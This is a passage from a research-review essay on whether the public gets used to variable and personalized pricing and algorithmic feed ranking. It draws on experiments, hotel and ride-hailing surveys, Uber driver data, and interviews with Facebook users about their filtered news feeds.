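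### Wrongs that worsen in small steps

The slippery slope argument about surveillance describes a wrong that gets worse over time, but none of these experiments included one. Gino and Bazerman reported in 2009 that people accept others' misconduct more readily when it worsens gradually than when it worsens all at once. A single paper is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and related research does not settle the question.

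In one of their dot experiments, with 37 students, Levari and colleagues cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%, in stages for some students and in a single step for others. Both groups widened their concept of blue by about the same amount. This is a fair test of whether the speed of a change in frequency matters. But the dots themselves did not become steadily bluer, whereas a practice might become steadily more intrusive.

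*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* reviews research on the "moral slippery slope", the tendency of people in groups and organisations who have behaved unethically to do so again and go further. The paper's explanation is that misconduct weakens the wrongdoer's own moral sensitivity. This may well happen to employees who keep extending a practice, but not necessarily to the customers and regulators who watch them.

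A direct test would give two groups of shoppers the same final pricing system but introduce it at different speeds. One group might use an app that began using one more kind of personal data to set prices each month, with a notice each time. The other group would get all the changes at once in the final month. If the first group objected less to the finished system, the gradual introduction would have caused the difference.

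### Discrimination by software and by people

People may also react less strongly to what an algorithm has done than to what a person has done, even the first time they hear about it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked participants to read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An external audit had traced the cause to the first screening of applications. Some participants read that an algorithm did the screening, and others that a human resources specialist did.

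Participants were less outraged by the algorithm's decisions than by the specialist's, with average ratings of 61.10 and 73.40 out of 100. The standardized difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was 0.42 among 770 people. The first 240 recruits had shown no significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan for a larger sample and continued. The result held after a correction for multiple tests. Five further studies of discrimination by race, age or sex also found less outrage at algorithms, with standardized differences from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population.

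Bigman and colleagues explain the gap by the motives people attribute to the decision-maker, since participants thought the algorithm less prejudiced than the specialist. To test this, they varied the company whose programmers had written the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale when the company was known for treating women badly, almost the same as for a human decision-maker (5.85), and 4.96 when the company was egalitarian. Lack of technical knowledge does not seem to explain the gap, because among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies it was wider for those who said they knew more about AI.

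Complaints, however, are usually about a company rather than its software, and results on how people judge the company are mixed. In one study, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were already somewhat more outraged at a company that screened applications by algorithm than at one that did not (23.58 against 11.42). Learning about the discrimination raised outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but both groups ended at a similar level (64.50 with the algorithm and 60.15 without). In another study, participants who compared the two kinds of company side by side judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less inclined to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

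Even the finding about motive is in dispute. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports the opposite result from four studies with 1,252 participants. People saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is not simply between rival research groups.

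If an agency receives fewer complaints about software than about employees who do the same thing, it cannot assume that the public has habituated. People may have blamed the software less from the start. A company could encourage this by presenting a price or a rejection as the output of a neutral system, and a regulator could counter it by naming the people who chose the system's goals.

### Known wrongs and unseen practices

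Participants in the repetition experiments read headlines about acts they already recognised as wrong, such as slapping a crying baby. They rated new headlines about 80 out of 100 for unethicality, and repetition weakened that reaction. Someone who receives a personalized price without knowing it has no initial reaction for repetition to weaken.

Bigman and colleagues likewise presented the discrimination to their participants as an established fact. An audit had found it and identified its cause, so participants did not have to notice a pattern in their own rejected applications. A real applicant sees one refusal and may put it down to bad luck or a strong field of candidates. A real case resembles the one in the experiment only after someone else has investigated it.

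The experiments are therefore more useful for understanding what happens after a practice becomes public than before. For example, they apply fairly well to the years of news stories about surveillance pricing, but poorly to the years before the first story.

Even for visible practices, the experiments differ from real life because participants only read about wrongs that neither harmed nor benefited them. A passenger who pays a surge fare may be angrier than someone who reads about it, but the passenger also gets a ride home in the rain. Each later ride also gives the passenger new evidence about whether the system works, so weaker objections after a year could come from learning instead of habituation.

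### Separating first reactions from habituation

Existing experiments do not isolate how repeated use of a practice affects people's judgment of it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (July 2026) set out a method that could do so, though they wrote it for a different purpose. Their subjects are people who make decisions with an algorithm's advice, such as doctors, and the outcomes are what happens to the patients. They use "habituation" to mean any change that comes with repeated exposure, whether doctors learn to use the advice well, come to trust it too much or start ignoring it.

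The method compares three situations at the same time, t. Doctors may have had the algorithm's advice for every decision so far, may be getting it for the first time, or may never have had it. The immediate effect, δ, is the average outcome with first-time advice minus the average outcome with none. The habituation effect, Δ, is the average outcome with advice all along minus the average outcome with first-time advice. When the two are added, the first-time average cancels out. What remains is the total effect, τ, which is the difference between always having advice and never having it:

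τ = δ + Δ

To estimate all three, researchers need people who start at different times. Wang and Baiocchi assign starting times at random, keep some doctors on the advice throughout and give others none. They also withdraw the advice from some doctors at staggered times, to test whether doctors who have relied on it then make worse decisions than those who never had it. They reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated exposure.

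To study public judgment, researchers might recruit several thousand people to use a grocery delivery app for 12 weeks. Some would see surge pricing from the first week, some would always see fixed prices, and the rest would switch from fixed prices to surge pricing in a randomly chosen week. In week 12, everyone would rate how unfair the app's pricing was, from 0 to 100.

Suppose, hypothetically, that people with fixed prices gave an average of 20, people new to surge pricing gave 70, and people who had seen it since the first week gave 55. The immediate effect would be 50 points, the habituation effect −15 and the total effect 35. A survey that compared only long-term users with people who had never seen surge pricing would measure the 35-point difference but would not show that the reaction had once been stronger.

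Trends over time can also mislead. If surge pricing had raised unfairness ratings by only 40 points among people who first encountered it in week 1, the total effect would have fallen from 40 to 35 points. That looks like almost no change, but first reactions would have grown by 10 points, perhaps because of critical news coverage, while habituation reduced the effect by 15. The nearly flat trend that Consumer Reports found in concern about connected devices could hide similar opposing changes, or first reactions and habituation may both have changed little.

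Besides unfairness, the researchers would need to measure annoyance, resignation and willingness to report the practice. To test for a shift in the baseline, they could ask everyone to judge a further step, such as prices based on personal data. If long-term users of surge pricing objected to this less than new users did, their baseline would probably have shifted. The researchers could then return some participants to fixed prices for several weeks and ask again to see whether it shifted back.

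To study an opaque practice, the researchers would have to vary both when it begins and when people learn of it. One group would receive personalized prices from the first week with a clear notice. A second would receive the same prices without a notice and be told in week 12. A third, the newcomers, would start receiving personalized prices around week 12 and be told at the same time as the second group. If unnoticed exposure does not habituate people to the method, the second group should object about as strongly as the newcomers, and only the first group should object less. However, the second group may have got used to the amounts they were paying, as experiments on price familiarity suggest, which would complicate the comparison. The study would also involve deceiving people about money, so the researchers would need general consent in advance and would have to refund any overcharge.

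Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's decisions. That assumption is even less safe for public opinion, because customers compare prices and share screenshots. Where people are likely to influence each other, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole groups or sites together. For an app, this could mean assigning whole towns.

Small effects would also make the study expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each, and more if they assigned people by town. Even with that many people, 12 weeks would be too short to observe the turnover of generations that Pauly described.

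## Surveys on variable pricing, from airline fares to personalized prices

A twelve-week study in an app would reveal little about changes that take a decade, so researchers rely on surveys to study them. The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from one hotel in Ithaca, New York.

### The same hotel in 1992 and 2001

By the early 1990s air travellers had long experience of yield management, in which an airline tries to earn as much as it can from each flight by charging different prices for similar seats, depending on when and on what terms people book. Hotels were beginning to copy the method, and Kimes (1994), in *Perceived Fairness of Yield Management*, asked whether hotel guests would accept it. Late in 1992 Kimes left about 500 questionnaires in rooms at Cornell University's Statler Hotel, half about airlines and half about hotels, and 118 guests replied. In autumn 2001 Kimes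 and Breffni Noone repeated five of the questions at the same hotel and received 65 replies. In 2011 a Brazilian team gave the full questionnaire to 200 students in Rio de Janeiro (Fernandes, Sancovschi and Gomes, 2017, *Percepções sobre a Justiça do Yield Management*).

In one scenario Lynn books five days ahead, while Dana books two days ahead and pays 10% more. Half the interest of the survey lies in a variant where the company never mentions this rule. Respondents rated each practice from 1 (highly acceptable) to 7 (highly unacceptable), with these average results:

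| Practice | Ithaca, 1992 | Ithaca, 2001 | Rio de Janeiro, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-booking surcharge, advertised | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Late-booking surcharge, undisclosed | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Discounts only for customers who push for them | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Advertised special rate, but only for customers who ask | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Neighbours who booked at different times and paid different prices | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

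Between 1992 and 2001, the rating of the advertised surcharge improved by 0.8 points and that of the undisclosed one by only 0.2. People may have become used to the rule they could see, whereas guests who paid a late-booking surcharge during the 1990s without knowing it could not have become used to it.

The samples are too small to establish this. The published averages and standard deviations suggest a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points for the 0.8-point improvement and about 0.6 points for the 0.2-point change. The difference between the two changes could therefore be due to chance, unless individual guests answered the two questions in very similar ways. Acceptance of the advertised surcharge probably grew, but there is only weak evidence that acceptance of the hidden one grew less.

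The effect of disclosure within each survey is much firmer. Hiding the rule worsened the rating by about 2 points in 1992, 2.6 in 2001 and 2.3 in Rio, around three times the change in the advertised version's rating over nine years. The questionnaire may have exaggerated this effect, since people who read both versions could see that disclosure was the only difference. Because the question described the hidden surcharge, their answers are a guide to how guests react when they find out about such a rule.

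In 1992, respondents found the advertised surcharge more acceptable from an airline (3.0) than from a hotel (4.3). In 2001, Kimes and Noone found no significant difference between the two industries on any question, and suggested that people had become accustomed to variable prices in hotels too. But their survey had only 38 replies about airlines and 27 about hotels, so a gap had to be about 1.1 points or more to be significant. A survey of that size would miss a gap as large as the one in 1992 more than a third of the time.

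Long experience with airlines had not made people tolerant of everything airlines did. They were more lenient with airlines than with hotels about rules that every flyer knew. They rated a cheap advance ticket that customers could not return but could move to another date at 2.3 for airlines, against 4.3 for the same terms at a hotel. But they were harsher on airlines for giving an advertised special rate only to customers who asked for it (6.7 against 6.0). The 2001 update mistakenly lists this practice as more acceptable from airlines.

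The surveys have other limits. About 60% of the 1992 respondents did not pay for their own business travel, so an employer would often have paid any surcharge. The second survey took place shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when airlines and hotels were short of customers, and that may have softened opinions of their prices for reasons unrelated to habit. Different people answered each survey, so the results can't show whether any individual's opinion changed.

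The Brazilian results do not fit a simple account of habituation. The students were more accepting than the American guests on all five questions, although about two fifths of them had not flown or stayed in a hotel in the previous three years. Some Rio hotel managers had earlier avoided yield management because they thought Brazilians were not ready for it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that constant advertising of special offers had made variable prices part of everyday culture, even for people who rarely travelled. They also warn against reading much into the comparison, because the surveys were many years apart and nobody recorded the nationality of the guests in Ithaca.

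### Knowing the rule and being used to it

Kimes thought passengers accepted variable fares because they had been exposed to them, and might consider them usual without considering them just. Wirtz and Kimes (2007) later studied the role of familiarity in two experiments, reported in *The Moderating Role of Familiarity in Fairness Perceptions of Revenue Management Pricing*. They tested whether perceived fairness depended on how a price was framed and on whether the respondent came out ahead or behind. Both factors had strong effects among people less familiar with the pricing practice, but neither had a significant effect among people who knew it well.

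If this holds outside the laboratory, it matters for oversight that relies on complaints. Customers who come off worse are the most likely to complain, but once a practice is familiar, they may judge it much as those who benefit do. A company would also have less need to call its ordinary price a discount, the kind of wording that made such a difference to Kahneman and colleagues' respondents. But a statistically insignificant effect may still exist, and the experiments measured opinions of fairness, not willingness to complain.

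"Familiar" can mean that people have learned the rule or that they have stopped reacting to it. Wayne Taylor and Kimes tested hotel prices on a larger American sample, varying the type of trip, the class of hotel and how much respondents were told about the rate. According to Hospitality Net's *Cornell Hospitality Research Study Finds that Guests Want to Know Hotels' Rate Rules*, only familiarity with the rate rules strongly affected perceived fairness. Hospitality Technology's *Can Direct Hotel Room Pricing Policy Explanations Strengthen Guest Loyalty?* summarises the same study but treats familiarity and understanding as separate influences, with familiarity having the larger effect. It adds that guests can accept a practice without considering it fair, and gives airline baggage fees as a doubtful case.

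If understanding variable pricing makes people more accepting of it, someone who learns the rule in five minutes should be about as tolerant as a frequent traveller, whereas if habit makes them more accepting, an explanation should have little effect. A survey of 120 travellers, *Impact of information on customer fairness perceptions of hotel revenue management*, supports the first explanation. Telling people only that a hotel's rates varied did not make the pricing seem fairer to them, even when they got a good rate, but giving them relatively complete information about the rules did. Some of what looks like a shifting baseline in hotels may therefore be informed acceptance. A company that keeps its pricing rules secret cannot win acceptance this way, although its customers may still get used to the prices.

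### Old practices that people still dislike

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, found that the oldest pricing practices were not the most popular, which suggests that time alone does not make a practice acceptable. In their November 2016 survey, 1,202 Dutch adults rated 15 pricing practices, some real and some invented. Each practice's score was the share of respondents who found it acceptable or very acceptable minus the share who found it unacceptable or very unacceptable.

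Airlines that raise fares when a flight is almost full scored −56%, although they had done so for decades. A shop that charges more for umbrellas when it rains scored slightly higher, at −47%, or −44% if it had almost sold out. Holiday cottages that cost more during school holidays, another old practice, scored −25%. Supermarket discounts for loyalty card holders scored highest, at +32%, and a hotel website that charges Apple users more scored lowest, at −75%.

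These answers are hard to reconcile with the ratings from Ithaca, where people found variable air fares fairly acceptable. The difference may lie in the questions. Kimes described a traveller who could have paid less by booking earlier, while Dutch respondents were asked about an airline that raised its price as seats ran out. Both describe the same pricing system, but a passenger could approve of one and condemn the other. In YouGov's survey, people in 17 markets divided about evenly on air fares, a result between the other two.

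Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no single feature that explained the whole ranking. Economists defend raising prices when supply is scarce because doing so directs goods to the people willing to pay most, but scarcity hardly affected the ratings. Transparent practices such as student discounts did well, but so did loyalty cards, whose holders can rarely see other people's discounts. People disliked prices they could not avoid, such as those at an airport McDonald's, but they also disliked a supermarket that charged more in an expensive street, where customers could walk to another shop. Practices described in the survey as discounts generally did better than those described as higher prices.

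Younger people were more accepting, as Pauly's account of generational turnover would predict. Each additional year of age was associated with a total score 0.27 points lower on a scale from 15 to 105, so a 40-year age gap corresponded to about 11 points, or 0.7 points per question. A single survey cannot show whether today's young adults will keep their views or become more critical as they age. People with higher incomes and more education were also more accepting, and Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that better-educated people may better understand the reasons for such pricing.

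### Surge pricing after the multiplier

Uber originally made surge pricing obvious. When demand exceeded the supply of drivers, the app showed a pop-up notice and a multiplier, and riders had to work out how it affected their fare. In June 2016, MacRumors (2016) reported that Uber was replacing both with an upfront fare and promising "no complicated math and no surprises". Riders would know the total before they booked but would find it harder to tell whether they were paying a surge price.

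This change makes later calm among riders hard to interpret. People may have got used to surge pricing, or they may have stopped noticing when it applied. Surveys from before and after 2016 could help distinguish these explanations, but no one seems to have published results from asking riders the same question about the fairness of surge pricing in different years. There is also no good early figure to compare with current opinion.

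Some behavioural evidence suggests that a visible multiplier still put riders off years later. For a time, Uber let drivers in California set their own multipliers. When it withdrew the feature as the state reopened after the pandemic, it told drivers that 80% of riders matched with a multiplier above the standard fare had declined the ride and not requested another. Uber was justifying an unpopular decision, and riders may have found the price too high. The figure also does not show how many would have paid the same amount if the app had presented it as an ordinary fare.

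The closest thing to a repeated survey of riders is about cost. Gridwise, a company that collects data from drivers, surveyed 1,000 ride-hailing and delivery customers about their habits in January 2026. Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026) reports that 60.4% had cut back because of higher prices, up 16.6% from a similar survey in December 2024. The earlier share was therefore about 52%, or 44% if the increase is in percentage points. Average fares rose 9.6% in the meantime. Riders evidently cared about the higher prices, but someone who takes the bus because a ride costs too much may not object to how the company set the fare.

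Riders now see a price with little to compare it to. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft fares in March and April 2026, generally within six minutes of each other and often within the same minute. On the 30 routes they priced without travelling, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices, and the highest was more than double the lowest. CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* describes a smaller check in Los Angeles with similar results.

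Both companies deny that these were the same rides. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) attributes the differences to changing market conditions, not personalization, and Lyft suggested that dozens of people checking one route at once could have raised demand. Consumer Reports did not control for driver supply, traffic or the exact position of each phone. But experts who reviewed the results doubted that a few dozen people could change prices so much, and on many routes groups of volunteers did see identical fares. Uber and Lyft acknowledge using personal data for promotions, so part of the variation in final prices is personalized even if base fares are not.

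The dispute extends to whether Uber rides have a baseline price. On one Florida route, Uber offered a volunteer a ride for $65.95 beside a crossed-out price of $82.08. Another volunteer saw $65.95 with no discount, and 40 more saw prices within a few cents of that. Based on comparisons like this, Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of the discounts in its tests to be fake. Uber replied that nobody can establish a true baseline price on its platform because market conditions are always changing. Keith Chen, an economist who helped create Uber's surge algorithm, disagreed and said that one could be identified from the data.

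Riders have no ordinary fare against which to judge a surge if Uber is right, whereas if Chen is right they could have one, but the app sometimes shows them a misleading substitute. Either way, a rider who came to accept the multiplier in 2015 had accepted a different system, in which the app showed that the fare had gone up and by how much.

Riders who can't see how fares are set come up with their own theories. Fortune (2026) describes suspicions among Uber customers that fares depend on how they pay, including a complaint that an advertised credit was a trap. Uber denies that payment type affects fares and says prices update every few seconds. Even if riders are wrong about the cause, they are right that they cannot check it. They would have little reason to trade such theories if they had quietly accepted the system.

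Uber drivers in the UK have lost a baseline for judging their pay. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%, and drivers could see what the passenger had paid. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, fares and pay began to vary independently, and drivers' weekly reports stopped showing the passenger's fare. Uber also forbids drivers from asking passengers what they paid. To recover the figures for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with 258 drivers who used their legal right to obtain their own data, covering more than 1.5 million trips.

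Uber's average share stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips the company took more than half. It took a larger share of expensive trips and sometimes lost money on others. Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show drivers a weekly average of its share, which can stay steady while individual trips vary widely. The drivers in the study were volunteers, who may have had more grievances than most. Binns and colleagues also found that hourly pay fell, but they do not claim that the new pricing alone caused this.

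One driver said they had all agreed to the change "because we do not have any other option". They were resigned to it but still suspicious, and drivers in the same workshop said that Uber was hiding how much it took.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers' old knowledge still applied by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in the next. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, after the new pricing began. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers might learn the new pattern in time and come to treat it as normal. However, the measure is erratic, because a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023.

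American drivers face similar uncertainty. When Uber extended algorithmic fares to drivers in many US cities in 2022, The Markup (2022) asked whether the company's list of pricing factors was complete, and Uber's spokesman did not answer. *FairFare (2025)*, a project that collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers, put Uber's overall share at 30%. Its researchers could not find out exactly when or where Uber had changed its pricing models. Anyone surveying riders or drivers before and after such a change would first need to know when it happened.

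### Whether acceptance carries over

In early 2024 the hamburger chain Wendy's withdrew remarks about dynamic pricing after customers objected to paying more at busy times. Its spokesperson said the company had never planned to raise prices when most customers visited. Shortly afterwards, in the CNN article *Why ‘dynamic’ pricing feels like such a scam*, Morrow contrasted the outrage with the response to air fares and Uber rides, where surge pricing was so ingrained that people hardly noticed it. Many of those who objected to Wendy's remarks had presumably paid extra for a ride at rush hour.

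The Wendy's episode is evidence that acceptance of variable pricing in one industry does not automatically carry over to another, though news reports of anger don't establish how many customers shared it. The episode also doesn't show whether people would have got used to the practice, because they objected before it began. A company that introduced small price changes without announcing them might have drawn fewer objections.

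Acceptance of one variable price may not even extend to other charges by the same company. Morrow reports that JetBlue angered customers when it began to vary checked-bag fees between $35 and $50 depending on the travel date. Passengers had decades of experience with variable fares, but they had a separate idea of what checking a bag should cost. But Amazon drew little protest when it changed its prices every few minutes, perhaps because shoppers rarely see the same item at two prices.

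Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), attributes the difference between industries to supply. In his view, customers tolerate fluctuating prices where seats or drivers are limited, but not in shops, where goods are plentiful. The Dutch survey counts against this explanation, because respondents answered almost identically whether the shop had plenty of umbrellas or was running out. Scarcity may still help a company justify its prices, even if people do not rely on it when judging an unfamiliar example.

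Research on other services suggests that customers judge each pricing rule separately. *Perceived fairness of revenue management practices in casual and fine-dining restaurants* (Tang, Repetti and Raab, 2019) found that diners considered premium prices on certain days fair in both casual and fine-dining restaurants, but non-refundable reservation fees fair only in fine dining. Diners who were more familiar with these practices also considered them fairer, although they may have been familiar with them because they chose restaurants whose prices they did not mind. In a study of cinemas, Choi, Jeong and Mattila (2015) found that people rated prices that varied by time of day, day of the week or time of booking as fairer than prices based on location or popularity.

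Customers seem most likely to accept a pricing rule from another industry when they know it in advance and can use it to pay less, by booking early or going on a Tuesday. EHL Hospitality Insights, a publication of a Swiss hotel school, is more optimistic for the industry and suggests that restaurant customers may come to accept variable prices with time, as hotel guests did. That could happen, but the hotel surveys mostly recorded growing acceptance of a surcharge that the company advertised.

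### Opinion on personalized pricing

A personalized price gives customers no such rule to learn. In three small focus groups held in April 2026 for the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), most participants distinguished sharply between prices based on market conditions and prices based on who the customer is. Their familiarity with variable pricing had not made personalized pricing acceptable to them, though the sample is too small to rule out a weaker influence.

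Large majorities have given similar answers elsewhere. In April 2016, before their survey on specific practices, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked 1,233 Dutch adults about online shops that charge different people different prices. More than 80% found this unacceptable and unfair to some degree, and more than 72% leaned towards a ban, although 57% said they had never experienced it. When the question described a discount based on browsing behaviour, about 65% still objected. Responses were nearly the same whether the discount went to the respondent or to someone else, so self-interest explains little of the dislike.

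Ten years later, nearly 80% of American voters called it unfair to set prices with personal data, and 76% supported efforts to end the practice, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026). The Dutch and American surveys used different questions in different countries, so they do not form a trend, but they give no sign that a decade of online shopping had made most people comfortable with the practice.

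The American figure comes from an organisation that campaigns against such pricing, and other polls have found less agreement. When Talker Research asked Americans about online retailers using personal data to set different prices, 62% were concerned, 28% were neutral and 10% were unconcerned. Manchester Times' *Is ‘surveillance pricing’ the next retail nightmare?* reports that 30% of respondents to the same poll thought personalized pricing could be fairer than charging everyone the same, and 33% saw no difference. That leaves at most 37% who thought it less fair, less than half the share in Groundwork Collaborative's poll.

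Wording probably accounts for some of this gap. Talker's respondents could picture a lower price for themselves or for someone with less money, while people asked about companies exploiting personal data are more likely to picture a higher one. The answer options also matter. The Canadian Press' *Most Canadians want to ban or regulate algorithmic pricing, poll shows* (2026) describes a poll of 1,931 Canadians in which half wanted a ban and another 31% preferred stricter regulation. The poll's definition of algorithmic pricing covered prices that depend on the time of day as well as on the buyer, so some respondents may have been thinking of surge pricing.

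In a poll for the United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that represents grocery workers, 68% of Americans thought surveillance pricing would raise prices and 5% thought it would lower them, according to Gizmodo's *Majority of Americans Support Ban on Surveillance Pricing and Electronic Shelf Labels*. BGR's *The Majority Of Americans Support Banning Surveillance Pricing* reports that 67% wanted a ban, including 61% of Republicans, though the question also covered digital price tags. The expectation of higher prices may be too pessimistic in some cases. Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study by two University of Chicago professors, who calculated that personalized prices could raise one company's profits by 55% while lowering the price for more than 60% of its customers.

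Objections based on cost could fade if shoppers mostly encountered personalized pricing as discounts. Loyalty cards are a precedent, and they were the most popular of the 15 practices in the Dutch survey, even though a supermarket can use them to build a profile of each customer and offer discounts that nobody else sees. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Dutch shoppers may see nothing special in the cards because so many people have one. But shoppers choose to carry a card and know when they are using it, and that choice seems to matter. In the Talker Research poll, 48% said they would be more likely to shop at a retailer that let them opt out of data-based pricing, even if they had to give up personalized discounts.

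## Surveys, interviews and user behaviour on feed ranking

Facebook gave its users no way to opt out when it introduced the News Feed in September 2006. Until then, people had kept up with friends by visiting their profiles one at a time. The new home page gathered friends' activity into a single list, so a change of relationship status that a few visitors might once have noticed now reached all of a user's friends. Within days, hundreds of thousands of Facebook's roughly ten million users joined a protest group on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologised and added privacy controls but kept the feed.

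The protesters objected to Facebook broadcasting their activity, not to software choosing which of their friends' posts they saw, so the end of the protest is poor evidence that people accepted ranking. The new controls may have satisfied some of them, and others probably came to find the feed useful.

In February 2016, Twitter users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter after reports that the company would stop showing posts strictly in chronological order. Twitter introduced the ranked timeline as an option within days and made it the default some weeks later. Users could switch it off, but Twitter later said that few had. Twitter's users had heard about the change in advance and knew what an unranked timeline looked like, whereas many people on Facebook did not know that their feed was ranked.

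### What Facebook's users knew

The best-known evidence comes from Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, who interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. All but one used the site every day. The interviewers asked participants whether a hypothetical friend's public story would appear in their feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) expected it would and did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. When they missed a friend's story, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

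The percentage is a rough guide at best. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and this sample was not random. The figure also describes users from more than a decade ago.

Participants who knew about the filter had not been members for noticeably longer than those who did not, nor did they have more friends on the site. But they visited it more often, about 27 times a day on average compared with seven. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post reached. Twelve of the 15 aware participants had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Their observations were a small, private version of the user-led audits that Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged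 Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*.

The unaware majority had spent years getting used to the filtered feed, but filtering itself had not become normal to them. They still expected a feed to show everything their friends posted, and they believed theirs did.

Bucher (2016) described moments when Facebook users became aware of the site's algorithm, such as seeing an advertisement for a brand of coffee while drinking that brand. Users get no such clue when a post doesn't appear in their feed.

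### Friends who seemed to have gone quiet

To reveal the filter, Eslami and colleagues built FeedVis, a program that showed participants two columns. One held everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and the other held only the posts Facebook had included in their feed. Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised at how much longer the first column was.

Eleven participants discovered that they had misjudged friends whose posts never reached them. Seven had thought these friends did not post, and a few had thought a friend had left Facebook. Some had taken the absence personally. One woman had never seen a particular friend post and had "always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person". According to Eslami and colleagues, users also wrongly concluded that friends had dropped them over political disagreements.

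These participants had noticed a problem but misidentified its cause. Someone who thinks a friend has lost interest has no reason to complain to Facebook, let alone to a regulator, so complaint counts would not measure this kind of harm. Users can often appeal when a platform removes one of their own posts, but platforms don't notify them when a friend's post is missing from their feed.

The people who wrote the missing posts could lose out too. One participant, shown a hidden post by a friend in difficulty, said the friend needed support and that they would have offered it. Another reported months later that they felt "less snubbed" when their own posts got little response, because they now knew many friends had never seen those posts.

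A mistaken belief of this kind might even come true. Most participants who already knew about the filter had noticed more posts from a friend after visiting the friend's page or liking something there. If they were right about how the software worked, a friend who dropped out of the feed would get fewer clicks and appear even less. Eslami and colleagues did not follow any friendships over time, so it is unknown how often this happened or whether it did serious damage.

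### Anger, then adjustment

Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what they had missed, including some who had known about the filter. Nine thought Facebook should not decide what they saw. But by the end of the session, which lasted one to three hours, 21 had come to appreciate the filter. Many of the hidden posts were birthday wishes and similar exchanges between other people.

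Participants approved more of how the software sorted posts than of how it sorted people. When Eslami and colleagues invited them to correct its choices, they moved 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", but 43% of their friends into a different category. One man was puzzled to find his brother among the people whose posts Facebook showed him only sometimes. Users can evidently be glad that their feed is sorted and still object to how the software treats their friends and family.

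Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later, and 21 of them had begun trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed's settings for the first time, and most of them tried to view posts by date. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends online, for example by liking posts more selectively. Three used Facebook less, partly because it kept moving the setting for recent posts. The woman who had thought she was not close to her friend had stopped using the site because she "felt like I was being lied to".

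Twenty-four of the 30 reported the same or greater satisfaction with the feed, and six reported less. The question asked only about change, so the 24 could include people who were just as unhappy with the feed as before. The study had no control group, and the ten people who did not reply may have felt differently. Still, most of those who replied do not seem resigned. They learned about the practice, found they could do something about it, and often did. The Chinese phone users Meng and colleagues interviewed also took precautions at first and gave up only after several more years, so a six-month follow-up may have been too short to show the same decline.

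### Awareness and attitudes since then

Most people don't use the word "algorithm" when they talk about their own feed, so researchers who want to know what people think about ranking can't rely on the term. In *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) therefore started from 45,448 user reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant in Google's app store. They grouped the negative reviews by topic, looked for problems that the apps' automated decisions could have caused, and described those problems to 286 people in a survey. Of 10,000 Facebook reviews written over five days in August 2018, 2,894 gave the app three stars or fewer. Many of those reviews will have had nothing to do with ranking, but a search for the word "algorithm" would have missed many that did.

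General awareness of ranking has probably grown since 2015, if only because of heavy news coverage, but people can know that software picks their posts without knowing how. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. That question was more demanding than the one about Sarah's story, so we cannot measure a trend by comparing the two figures.

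Europeans seem to have an unfavourable view of profiling, which means using data about people's behaviour to predict what will hold their attention. People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*, published shortly before the 2024 European elections, found that 55% were uncomfortable with profiling and 61% wanted it switched off. People v. Big Tech campaigns against the practice, and the phrase "behavioural profiling" is likely to put people off. Even if the true share who want it switched off is well below 61%, it is hard to reconcile with how commonly people scroll through profiled feeds.

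### Resignation and consent

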